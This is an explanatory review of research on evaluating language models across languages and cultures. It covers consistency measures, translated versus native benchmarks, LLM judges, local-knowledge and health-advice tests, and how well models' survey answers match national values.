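Separate scores for each language don't show whether a model gets the same questions right in each. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, give the example of a model that scores 60% in two languages but fails on entirely different questions in each. Like model B below, it would answer only 20% of the questions correctly in both languages.

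| Percentage of questions | Both right | English only | Korean only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Model B (invented) | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Real model, before training | 15.1 | 28.2 | 13.0 | 43.7 |
| Real model, after training | 34.8 | 27.1 | 6.7 | 31.4 |

*From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) trained a model on cybersecurity tasks that mixed English and Korean. When the model answered a question correctly only in English, it had the knowledge but couldn't use it in Korean, whereas when it was wrong in both languages, it may have lacked the knowledge. Training more than doubled the share of questions it got right in both languages. However, the accuracy gap between the languages grew from about 15 points to 20, as accuracy rose from 43.3% to 61.9% in English and from 28.1% to 41.5% in Korean.

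The simplest measure of consistency, which *MuBench* (2025) uses across 61 languages, is the share of questions on which a model picks the same option in two languages, whether or not it is right. This can flatter a model that gives the same answer to everything. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models voted on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency ranged from 97.9% for GPT-5.4 to 50% for Mistral. Grok gave the same vote in all four languages 83.3% of the time and DeepSeek 81.2%, which looks like a tie. But Grok voted yes only 6–17% of the time, depending on the language. A model voting at random with Grok's yes rates would agree with itself in all four languages on about 61% of questions, compared with about 14% for one with DeepSeek's. The usual correction is

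κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which comes to about 0.57 for Grok and 0.78 for DeepSeek. Resck and colleagues use a version of κ that also counts every invalid answer as a disagreement.

Consistency across languages is desirable only where the answer should stay the same. Resck and colleagues describe a model that has information showing its user is British but names Shakespeare when asked in English about literature and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. This is a fault because only the language has changed. But even in medicine, according to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), researchers have assumed, without proving it, that answers should match across languages. The best painkiller to recommend, for instance, depends on what local pharmacies sell.

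### What a translated test can stand in for

Translated tests use the same questions in every language, which makes scores easier to compare, but the questions reflect the place they came from. The most widely translated is MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from algebra to US history. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators check 2,850 of its questions and found that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the geographic references, 84.9% were to North America or Europe.

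Singh and colleagues released the test in 42 languages, with better translations and separate sets of culturally sensitive and culturally neutral questions. The rankings of 14 models shifted about twice as much on the sensitive questions as on the neutral ones. Some of that difference is probably noise, because the sensitive set was much smaller. The project also added no new local questions, so the Yoruba version still includes questions about American voters.

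Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, asked whether translated MMLU scores predict how models do on tests that people wrote in the language itself. They ran 29 models on translated MMLU and on native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so a correlation between the two scores could just reflect general ability. The researchers therefore compared two predictions for each native test:

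native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score

native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

The reading score comes from a comprehension test in the same language. If the second equation predicts clearly better than the first, the translated test adds predictive information. In the table, rank agreement is 1 when both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The next column gives the share of the variation between models that the second equation explains beyond the first.

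| Native test | Content | Rank agreement | Extra variation explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and health-profession exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Public broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
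| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3.5% | None |

"Robust" means that the improvement was statistically significant and remained when any one family of models was removed. The 3.5% for SwedishFacts could easily be due to chance.

The likely explanation is overlap in content. MMLU covers school and university subjects, so scores on its Swedish version predict results on a Swedish entrance exam, but it contains little about Swedish celebrities. Translated scores can still predict results on local content, as they did for the Norwegian quiz, even though annotators judged 75 of 100 sampled questions to be culturally sensitive. SwedishFacts is also the only test in which models write their answers instead of choosing from a list, so the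 format may be partly responsible. The weak result for the Estonian version of INCLUDE may be due to its small size of 224 questions.

All of this concerns only how models compare with one another. A translated test could rank 29 models perfectly for Denmark even if all 29 would fail the Danish citizenship test, so a developer who wants to know whether a model is good enough for Danes still needs Danish questions.

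### Languages with few tests or none

For most languages, developers have no such choice. Uppadhyay and colleagues catalogued 242 datasets from their 51 benchmarks, covering 219 of the thousands of languages people speak. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, but many languages appear in only one. The paper gives their share as 36%, although its count of 48 languages out of 219 is 22%. The survey found no tests in Oceanic languages, which include Samoan and Fijian, though with only 51 benchmarks it could easily have missed small local ones. When each language in each dataset is counted separately, 56% of the material is translated from English and 36% is native.

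The tests for smaller languages are also narrow. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest resources typically have tests for one to three. For the very lowest-resourced group, more than half of the testing is translation or classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Low-resource languages have almost no safety tests. A developer could truthfully report that a model does well on every available test in such a language without knowing whether the model's medical advice in that language is safe.

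With so few tests, it matters a lot if a model has already seen the questions in training. To check, Uppadhyay and colleagues compared models' scores on the original questions and on nine paraphrases. A model that does better on the original wording has probably memorized it. They found signs of this in 67.9% of the model and language combinations for PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but in only 1.7% for Global MMLU. The method needs good paraphrases, and language models write these less reliably in low-resource languages, so finding no signs of memorization in those languages is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions.

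Developers don't always use existing tests. Of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 35% came with no multilingual results. Only four (Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) came with results from safety tests in more than one language.

### Names that pass for culture

Testers can avoid answer keys by letting models write freely and examining the text for signs of culture. But a story may seem French only because its characters have French names. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. Most were stories and news items about people in 18 occupations. A language model picked out cultural details, such as croissants, the Tooth Fairy or an abacus, and rated how relevant each was to the three cultural contexts. On average, it rated the details as most relevant to the context of the output's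 language, which could be mistaken for cultural understanding.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict which language each detail came from, a task where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. With the original wording, the classifier was right 99% of the time, which is unsurprising because some details were in Chinese characters. Its accuracy fell to 72% after the details were translated into English, and to 56% once names were also replaced with a placeholder.

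Wording and names accounted for much of the apparent cultural difference, though some of it remained without them. Names are part of culture, and a story set in Chengdu probably should have a Grandma Li, but a model can choose that name just by knowing which names go with which language. The study also leaves most of the writing unexamined, since only 6.6% of the stories and news items contained a detail that counted as cultural. The classifier processed those details without the surrounding text.

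### When to trust an LLM judge

Because human raters are expensive, many testers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge's mistakes can hide a gap in quality between languages. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions well in English and 60% in Swahili, and the judge passes every good answer but also 10% of the bad English answers and 40% of the bad Swahili ones. The measured scores would be 82% and 76%, so a 20-point gap would look like a 6-point one.

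Automated judges do better on some tasks than others. In the study by Feng and colleagues, automated labels of the main character's gender matched people's labels for 91% of English texts and about 82% of French and Chinese ones. The model was much less reliable at rating how relevant cultural details were. On a seven-point scale, its rating was within two points of a person's only 64% of the time, even though that is a lenient standard. But people also agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the difficulty is the question itself.

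*Gold vs. Translation* tested how well GPT-5.2 could judge whether questions in several languages were culturally sensitive. On 500 native questions, it agreed with the majority of three native-speaking annotators 90.6% of the time. On questions from Global MMLU, which were originally written in English, it agreed with human labels only 73.3% of the time and missed 38% of the sensitive ones. During development, the researchers had noticed that it overlooked implicit American references. A judge that treats American culture as the default may not recognise such references as cultural.

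Even 90% agreement with annotators can be weak evidence that a judge is accurate. Annotators labelled 97 of the 100 Danish questions culturally sensitive, so a judge that labelled every question sensitive would have agreed with them 97% of the time. Testers should therefore correct for chance agreement, as with κ above, and check how often the judge mislabels each kind of case.

An LLM judge is trustworthy in another language if it agrees with native speakers about as well as they agree with each other when grading a sample of the same kind of answers in that language, and if its errors don't favour particular groups or models. Good results in English or on factual questions don't show that a judge can grade, for example, politeness in Korean. Oh and colleagues warn of circularity, since a judge with the same cultural frame as the model it grades may approve of the same mistakes. A judge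 that would have suggested beef for the dinner in Chennai is unlikely to mark down an answer that does so. Uppadhyay and colleagues note that earlier studies found judges least reliable in low-resource languages, where it can also be hardest to find people to check them.

### The anthropologists' objection

Like Orlowski and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues hold that culture isn't a list of facts, and they criticize existing tests on that basis. Most of the 20 benchmarks they chose to review treat culture as facts or survey answers, whereas anthropologists generally see it as something people do and argue about. Six benchmarks count the majority's answer as correct and so ignore disagreement. AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticize tests that reduce moral judgement to rating scales, remove the context of a situation, or take their material from Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users tend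 to be Western, male and urban. They recommend that local communities help design tests, and that tests record disputes and examine how models behave in realistic interactions.

Oh and colleagues extend the objection to tests that have no cultural label. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season, but a test of email writing adapted from English wouldn't check for one. They quote a Korean user who felt a bit offended when ChatGPT suddenly switched to informal speech, though the content of its answer could have been entirely correct. They also doubt questionnaires about values, partly because rewording a question can change a model's answers as much as changing the culture does.

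Test builders can argue that a fixed list is enough for emergency numbers and similar facts. For other subjects, they can at least have insiders write the questions. Branco and colleagues hired nine students to write 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, such as the year of the republican revolution. The questions didn't mention Portugal. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% right, and 78% when told to assume a Portuguese context. On a Portuguese test in the style of BLEnD, it got 55% with or without that instruction. Much of its trouble with the students' questions therefore came from not assuming a Portuguese context by default, rather than from ignorance. The BLEnD-style test couldn't show this because its questions typically name the country.

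The Portuguese test covers only the aspects of culture that can be captured in questions with a single factual answer. Its question writers also looked for questions that chatbots get wrong, which lowers the scores by design. Brazilians speak Portuguese too, so a model that sensibly asked which country's republican revolution the user meant would lose a mark.

Researchers can also measure a model's cultural default without an answer key. Miao and colleagues asked models questions with no right answer, then added only "I am from" and a country to the conversation and counted how often the answer changed. The country that changes the answers least often is closest to the model's default. For one version of Qwen, a Chinese model, that country was China.

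Tests of whole conversations would come closer to what the anthropologists want, but they are harder to repeat and compare. Uppadhyay and colleagues found a similar trade-off among existing tests: those with the strongest cultural grounding cover the fewest languages. A developer could use a broad translated test to find languages where a model is plainly weak, and pay for local questions and raters in the languages where it seems to do well, because a translated test is most likely to give false reassurance there.

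## Evidence on local knowledge and everyday advice

The best models now answer exam questions almost as well in other widely spoken languages as in English. They do much worse when a question requires local knowledge or when good advice depends on hints about who is asking, but the tests that show this are harder to interpret and mostly cover older models.

### Exam questions in other languages

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for businesses that build on its Claude models, reports results on Global MMLU, the translated test of school and university subjects. The page covers four current models, from Fable 5.2, the most capable, to Haiku 5.5, the cheapest. The figures below show the percentage by which each score falls short of the same model's English score.

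| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| German | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Indonesian | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Hindi | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Swahili | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Yoruba | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 13.0 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Fable 5.2's score is 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English, and Haiku 5.5's is 13% lower. If both models got 10 questions in 100 wrong in English, Fable 5.2 would get about 11 wrong in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 about 22. A clinic in Nigeria that chose the cheapest model would therefore give its Yoruba-speaking patients noticeably worse service than its English-speaking ones.

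Small differences in the table don't mean much. Anthropic leaves out questions that a safety filter blocked or that the model didn't answer. These make up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a score, and all of Fable 5.2's gaps are smaller than that. The scores also come from the highest reasoning effort setting, so a deployer who lowers it to cut costs might see wider gaps.

A bigger limitation is that the table shows only 15 of the test's 42 languages. It omits Russian, Vietnamese, Turkish, Amharic and Hausa, for example, and its only sub-Saharan African languages are Swahili and Yoruba. Anthropic says that Claude has "meaningful capabilities" even in languages with less digital text, but it gives no figures for most of them. All four models score lowest in Yoruba, so the gap may well be wider in a language with even less text.

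The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, from August 2026, plots each language's number of speakers against the number of web addresses in that language. Languages of rich countries have plenty of pages, while languages of low- and middle-income countries have few, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. The economist who wrote it, Daniel Gerszon Mahler, concludes that models are often too inaccurate to be useful in those places, but he didn't test any models.

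Anthropic's scores fit this account only in part. Haiku 5.5's five lowest results are in Yoruba, Swahili, Bengali, Hindi and Arabic, whose speakers live mainly in low- and middle-income countries. But Indonesian is about level with German, and with Fable 5.2 even Hindi and Bengali are within a point of English. A shortage of text is still quite a good predictor of which languages score lowest, but it now lowers the strongest models' scores only slightly on this kind of test.

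The models also do well on locally written exam questions. According to a Hacker News commenter's summary, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives averages of 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU, which tests Indian languages, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which collects local exam questions in 44 languages. These averages could hide very poor results in a particular language, and the three tests differ in difficulty. Still, a model that knew only what is in American textbooks couldn't answer nine in ten local exam questions correctly.

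### Questions that need local knowledge

Exams seldom cover everyday matters such as what people eat for breakfast or how to behave at a neighbour's funeral. Two earlier tests did, and their results shaped the common view that models know rich countries best. BLEnD (2024) covers 16 countries in 13 languages, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe its main finding as a strong disparity between high- and low-resource languages. On CulturalBench (2025), a set of human-written multiple-choice questions about 45 parts of the world, models scored far below humans, particularly on regions with little presence in their training data. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are better treated as a record of earlier models than as a guide to what a user would find today.

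*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets models a harder task. It has 2,610 questions in 14 languages, covering about 51 countries and regions. Each describes a situation and requires a short answer based on both local knowledge and reasoning. One question, in Chinese, is about choosing flowers in late August. The model has to work out which festival falls then and recall its customs and what different flowers symbolize. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings, some of which appear below.

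| Model | Web search | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 37.9% |
| GPT-5 | No | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 36.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | No | 23.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | Yes | 17.6% |

The 15 results range from 17.6% to 44.5%, and they are low partly by design. Three older models first tried each draft question, and if two or more got it right, annotators tried to make it harder. For example, they might replace Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there, or combine the entry rules for Hong Kong and Bangkok in one question. The researchers then removed every question that all 15 combinations had answered correctly. The scores therefore show how 2025's models did on questions selected for difficulty, and don't measure how often a model will be wrong about a traveller's ordinary question. Lin and colleagues also compare the models only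 with each other, and many locals would struggle with some of these questions too.

CulturALL doesn't show a simple divide between rich and poor countries either. Serbian was one of the easier languages and Japanese one of the harder ones, though Japanese has far more text online. How the questions were written may explain this. A native speaker worked on the Serbian questions, while the annotator for Japanese was a Chinese speaker who had studied the language for ten years and lived in Japan for one. Chinese learners of Korean and Spanish also handled the questions in those languages. GPT-4o drafted some questions from posts that the researchers had found on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, using Chinese search terms. Some questions about Japan may therefore reflect what Chinese visitors notice there.

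Comparisons that use the same questions throughout are more informative. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points but made little difference to the Qwen models, so access to local information helps only if the model can use it. When Lin and colleagues translated the questions into English, the best score fell from 44.5% to 36.4%. An earlier study, by contrast, found that models do better when people ask about a culture in English. Part of the fall could be due to details that GPT-4o lost in translation, but a Vietnamese user asking about Vietnam can't assume that switching to English will help.

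### Which country a model picks

A model that can answer many questions about a user's country may still write about a different one. To find out which countries models favour, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put 1,320 open questions about subjects such as food, family values and traditional dances to eight models in 24 languages. None of the eight is among today's leading models. The questions named no country, and the prompt told the model to be brief and to choose the place itself. GPT-4o-mini then identified the countries in each answer.

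Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. Speakers of low-resource languages were thus more likely than English speakers to get an answer about a country that uses their language. But that country may not be their own, since an answer about Spain counts as a match for a question asked in Spanish from Peru.

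Among the remaining answers, Japan came up 13,261 times and the United States 9,518 times, while India, China and France came up far less often. Five models picked Japan more often than the United States, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked them equally often, and GPT-4o-mini and Command R picked the United States more often. In English, Japan came up 2,893 times in 10,560 answers, or 27%, almost as often as all the countries where English is an official language combined.

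The paper's title, which asks why all models are "obsessed" with Japanese culture, overstates this result. The totals leave out each country's own language, so they exclude mentions of the United States in English, the language in which Japan did best. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan's lead shrinks from 39% to 18% (10,368 mentions against 8,782), and each country leads in eleven of them. The models were also told to choose a place. Japan is a reasonable choice for anyone asked to pick a country and describe its traditional arts, and choosing it doesn't mean assuming that the listener is Japanese. On politics and history, Japan fell to third or fourth place. The study therefore shows which countries models choose as examples, but it is weaker evidence about what they assume when a user asks for a dinner menu.

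To find out when these preferences arise, the researchers compared versions of open models from different stages of training, in English only. They measured how evenly the answers were spread, using entropy scaled so that 0 means a single country gets every mention and 1 means all countries get the same number. The spread narrowed between pre-training and the finished model in 11 of 12 cases, even though ten of the models named more countries at least once. The OLMo family also has a version from the middle of post-training, after the model has learned from example answers:

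| Model | After pre-training | After example answers | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Most of the narrowing happened when the models learned from example answers, and later training reversed little of it. This suggests that the example answers were the source, though Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had to reword the questions as unfinished sentences for models fresh from pre-training, which can only continue text. They didn't search the example answers for the reason the models' answers converge on Japan in particular, so that remains unexplained.

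### Health advice from hints

Cultural mistakes can do more harm in health advice than in a chat about dances, because a patient's habits can affect whether a treatment works and patients don't always mention them. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up hints about such habits. They invented 60 patients, ten for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), and had GPT-5.2 write 18 past conversations between each patient and an AI assistant. The patients never say where they are from, though one might mention eating halal food. The tested model then answers 52 questions from health forums as if each patient had asked them.

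To avoid treating everyone from a culture alike, the researchers gave each patient a random stance on each of the culture's values, +1 for holding it and −1 for not. A patient's attitude to a custom is the average of their stances on the values behind it. The patient follows the custom if the average is above zero and avoids it if the average is below zero. If the average is exactly zero, the custom isn't scored. The example below uses customs from the Afghan list and an invented patient who is religious (+1) but cares little about family duty (−1) or about privacy and honour (−1).

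| Custom | Values behind it | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasts during Ramadan and may need medicine at other times | Religion (+1) | +1 | Follow |
| Lets a husband or father decide | Religion (+1), family duty (−1) | 0 | Not scored |
| Needs early reassurance about confidentiality | Privacy and honour (−1), family duty (−1) | −1 | Avoid |

Suppose this patient asks how to take a tablet whose label says three times a day with food. GPT-5.2 has turned the scored customs into a checklist and grades the answer against it. An answer that mentions the fast and suggests asking a pharmacist about doses between sunset and dawn would pass the first item. An answer that says only "breakfast, lunch and dinner" would fail that item but pass the one on confidentiality, because it doesn't bring the subject up.

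The follow rate F is how often answers accommodate customs that patients follow, and the avoid rate A is how often they respect patients' wish to avoid a custom. The overall score combines the two so that a model can't do well on only one of them:

score = 2 × F × A / (F + A)

| What the model was given | GPT-5.2, follow | GPT-5.2, avoid | Gemini 2.5 Pro, follow | Gemini 2.5 Pro, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
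| The question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Past conversations too | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| Also told to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| The customs stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

With the past conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 0.115 out of 1, the highest of the five models in the study, and Llama's 90-billion-parameter model scored lowest, at 0.049. A high avoid rate, which Varadarajan and colleagues treat as resistance to stereotypes, can also come from ignoring culture, since an answer that does so will often avoid a custom by accident. GPT-5.2 got almost half of these items right with no information about the patient (first row). The researchers similarly attribute the imbalance between the two rates to a Western default.

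The low follow rates probably exaggerate how bad the advice is. The average Chinese patient follows about eight of the listed customs, which include taking warm drinks when ill, consulting older relatives and avoiding appointments on the 4th, 14th and 24th. A reply about a rash that covered all of them would be very strange. A doctor should also sometimes argue against certain customs, such as stopping a medicine as soon as the symptoms go away. The grading is also rough. On 50 answers, GPT-5.2's grades matched those of each of two human annotators less than two thirds of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other on 74%.

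Differences between the rows are more reliable, because the questions and checklists stay the same. Stating the customs outright more than tripled GPT-5.2's follow rate compared with giving it only the conversations, so it could have adapted many more answers to what the patients had mentioned in passing. Miao and colleagues found the same weakness with temperatures and distances, and in both studies an instruction to think about the user's background helped. Both models in the table are now behind their developers' best, and newer ones may notice more of what patients mention. Afghan patients got the worst results, with an average score of 0.088.

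### Recipes for real people

CCBench's patients are simulated, and none of the studies above followed people who acted on a model's advice, so it is unknown how often a cultural mistake leads to a missed dose or something as minor as a bad meal. One recent study did ask a few real people what they thought of the advice. It was presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and MBZUAI, a university for AI research in Abu Dhabi, describes it in the article *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026).

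The paper mainly examines whether models' answers reflect how cultures resemble each other. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible answer. They treated countries with similar probabilities as similar, which gave a map of resemblances for each domain. They described each map with two measures: effective rank, which is how many distinct patterns the map contains, and the spectral gap ratio, which is how much the countries agree. Currency has many patterns and little agreement, because nearly every country has its own. Religion has few patterns, with countries grouped into blocs. Food should have many patterns and considerable agreement, since neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes.

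All eight models put food in the same category as currency, treating it as specific to each country even though neighbouring cuisines such as Thai and Lao have much in common. The researchers suspect that models learn national food as a set of separate stereotypes. But their comparison with people makes the result less clear-cut. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They ranked convenience food among the domains that vary least, but they put national dishes with currency among those that vary most, much as the models did.

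This weakness affects how models represent every country, so it doesn't by itself put Laos at a disadvantage to France. It also didn't shrink with model size. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model did better than its 70-billion-parameter one. But the study tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the much larger commercial models have the same problem.

For the practical test, ten volunteers described their breakfasts. GPT-4o then played users based on those descriptions and asked six models for recipes in a total of 1,200 conversations. An LLM judge rated how well each recipe suited the user and how hard the model tried to find out what the user wanted. The Llama models, which had done well on the maps, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, despite good results on older tests of facts. Aya 8B improved only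 when the prompt told it to ask about the user's background.

Seven of the volunteers then rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which model was which. They ranked the models much as the judge had but, according to MBZUAI, found the recipes repetitive and shallow. Many were clichés or slight variations on a single dish. Seven raters are too few to establish how good models are at suggesting breakfast, but their ratings show that a model can rank first in a comparison like this one and still give advice that its intended users don't find useful.

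## Evidence on values and behaviour

A model can contain a lot of information about a country and still answer moral questions the way people somewhere else would. It can also behave differently depending on the setting, for instance by flattering users in one country and correcting them in another. Researchers have mostly studied models' values with opinion surveys and their behaviour with simulated conversations.

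### Placing a model on a map of values

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and other matters, usually more than 1,000 per country. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to map societies on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The two axes explain about 71% of the variation between societies, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

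To place a model on the map, researchers give it the ten questions, such as how important God is in its life or how justifiable abortion is. They convert its answers into coordinates in the same way as a country's average answers, then measure the straight-line distance to each country:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues measured how far the answers of five OpenAI models were from those of people in different countries. When they told GPT-4o only that it was an average human being, its answers were 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. When they told it to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, the average distance across 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance shrank for 71% of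 them. Jordan's distance fell to 0.36, but Finland's rose to 2.43.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. They compared the probability that an Anthropic model gave to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

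Asking the model how someone from Russia would answer moved its answers closer to those of Russians, but asking in Russian didn't. The shift sometimes reflected a stereotype. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model answered "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time. About 31% of Russians give that answer, roughly the same share as Americans.

### What newer models express

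Newer models give similar results. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping with 12 models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, though that half is broad and also contains countries such as Uruguay.

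Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models up to GPT-5 with people in 66 countries on 144 questions. They asked each model for the percentage of people who would choose each option. For a question with N options, the score is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is how many steps along the answer scale the average answer would have to move for the two sets of percentages to match. A score of 0.90 on a four-option question means 0.3 of a step. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored highest with the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89) and lowest with Egypt and Myanmar (both 0.79).

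However, a high score can be misleading. Chileans' answers are close to the world average, so any moderate set of answers will score well with Chile. Liu and colleagues used the world average as a baseline and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were further than the average from Chile's, closer than the average to those of some rich countries, and not especially close to China's.

The most recent models are much better at describing a country once someone names it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four of them on the ten map questions for 40 countries and compared the results with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. Its map has a smaller scale than Tao and colleagues' map, with the average country 0.40 from the centre.

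| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Average lag in years | Share of real change captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 68% |

When no country was named, all four models did worse than simply placing every country at the centre of the map would have done. Naming the country cut the error by more than half, but three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression. The error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40), and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. A shortage of text does not easily explain the errors about Japan. The models mostly distinguished between countries, whereas *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025)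 had found that earlier models put all countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale.

Daryani and colleagues asked models to estimate how a population would answer, so their results show how accurately models can estimate national opinion. The results are weaker evidence about the values that shape a model's answers to users' own questions.

The last two columns of the table concern change over time. The lag is the gap between a country's latest survey and the survey that best matched the model's answers. Random error would also produce a lag on this measure, because a model's answers can match the latest survey or an earlier one but not a later one. The last column provides stronger evidence. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models' answers typically moved only about half to two thirds as far. Six countries, including India and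 Japan, had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 attempts. Telling a model the year hardly helped.

### Does the language of the question matter?

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether models' answers reflect local values more closely when people ask in their own language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, and volunteers who spoke each language checked the translations. Switching language changed the answers, but telling the model to reply as an Egyptian, for example, brought them closer to Egyptians' answers than asking in Arabic did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models leaned towards the values of four of the 11 countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

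Liu and colleagues, on the other hand, report that asking in a country's language improved alignment in over 82% of 240 comparisons. That figure counts improvements of any size. Their scores for China and Germany show how large they were:

| How the question was put | China, GPT-5 | China, average of 8 models | Germany, GPT-5 | Germany, average of 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.883 | 0.841 |
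| In the local language | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.880 | 0.861 |
| In English, "answer as a local" | 0.895 | 0.836 | 0.913 | 0.861 |
| In the local language, "answer as a local" | 0.898 | 0.859 | 0.913 | 0.877 |

Across the eight models, most of them now old, asking in a country's language improved the match with that country's values about as much as naming the country did, and doing both improved it more. For GPT-5, naming the country accounted for most of the improvement and the language added almost nothing, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but a user in Germany probably shouldn't expect German values from a strong model just because the question is in German.

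### Randomness or representation

All of this assumes that a model's survey answers reflect something stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes don't affect a question's meaning, but they often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. If such changes can move a model's answers further than countries typically differ, a single survey can't show which country the model resembles.

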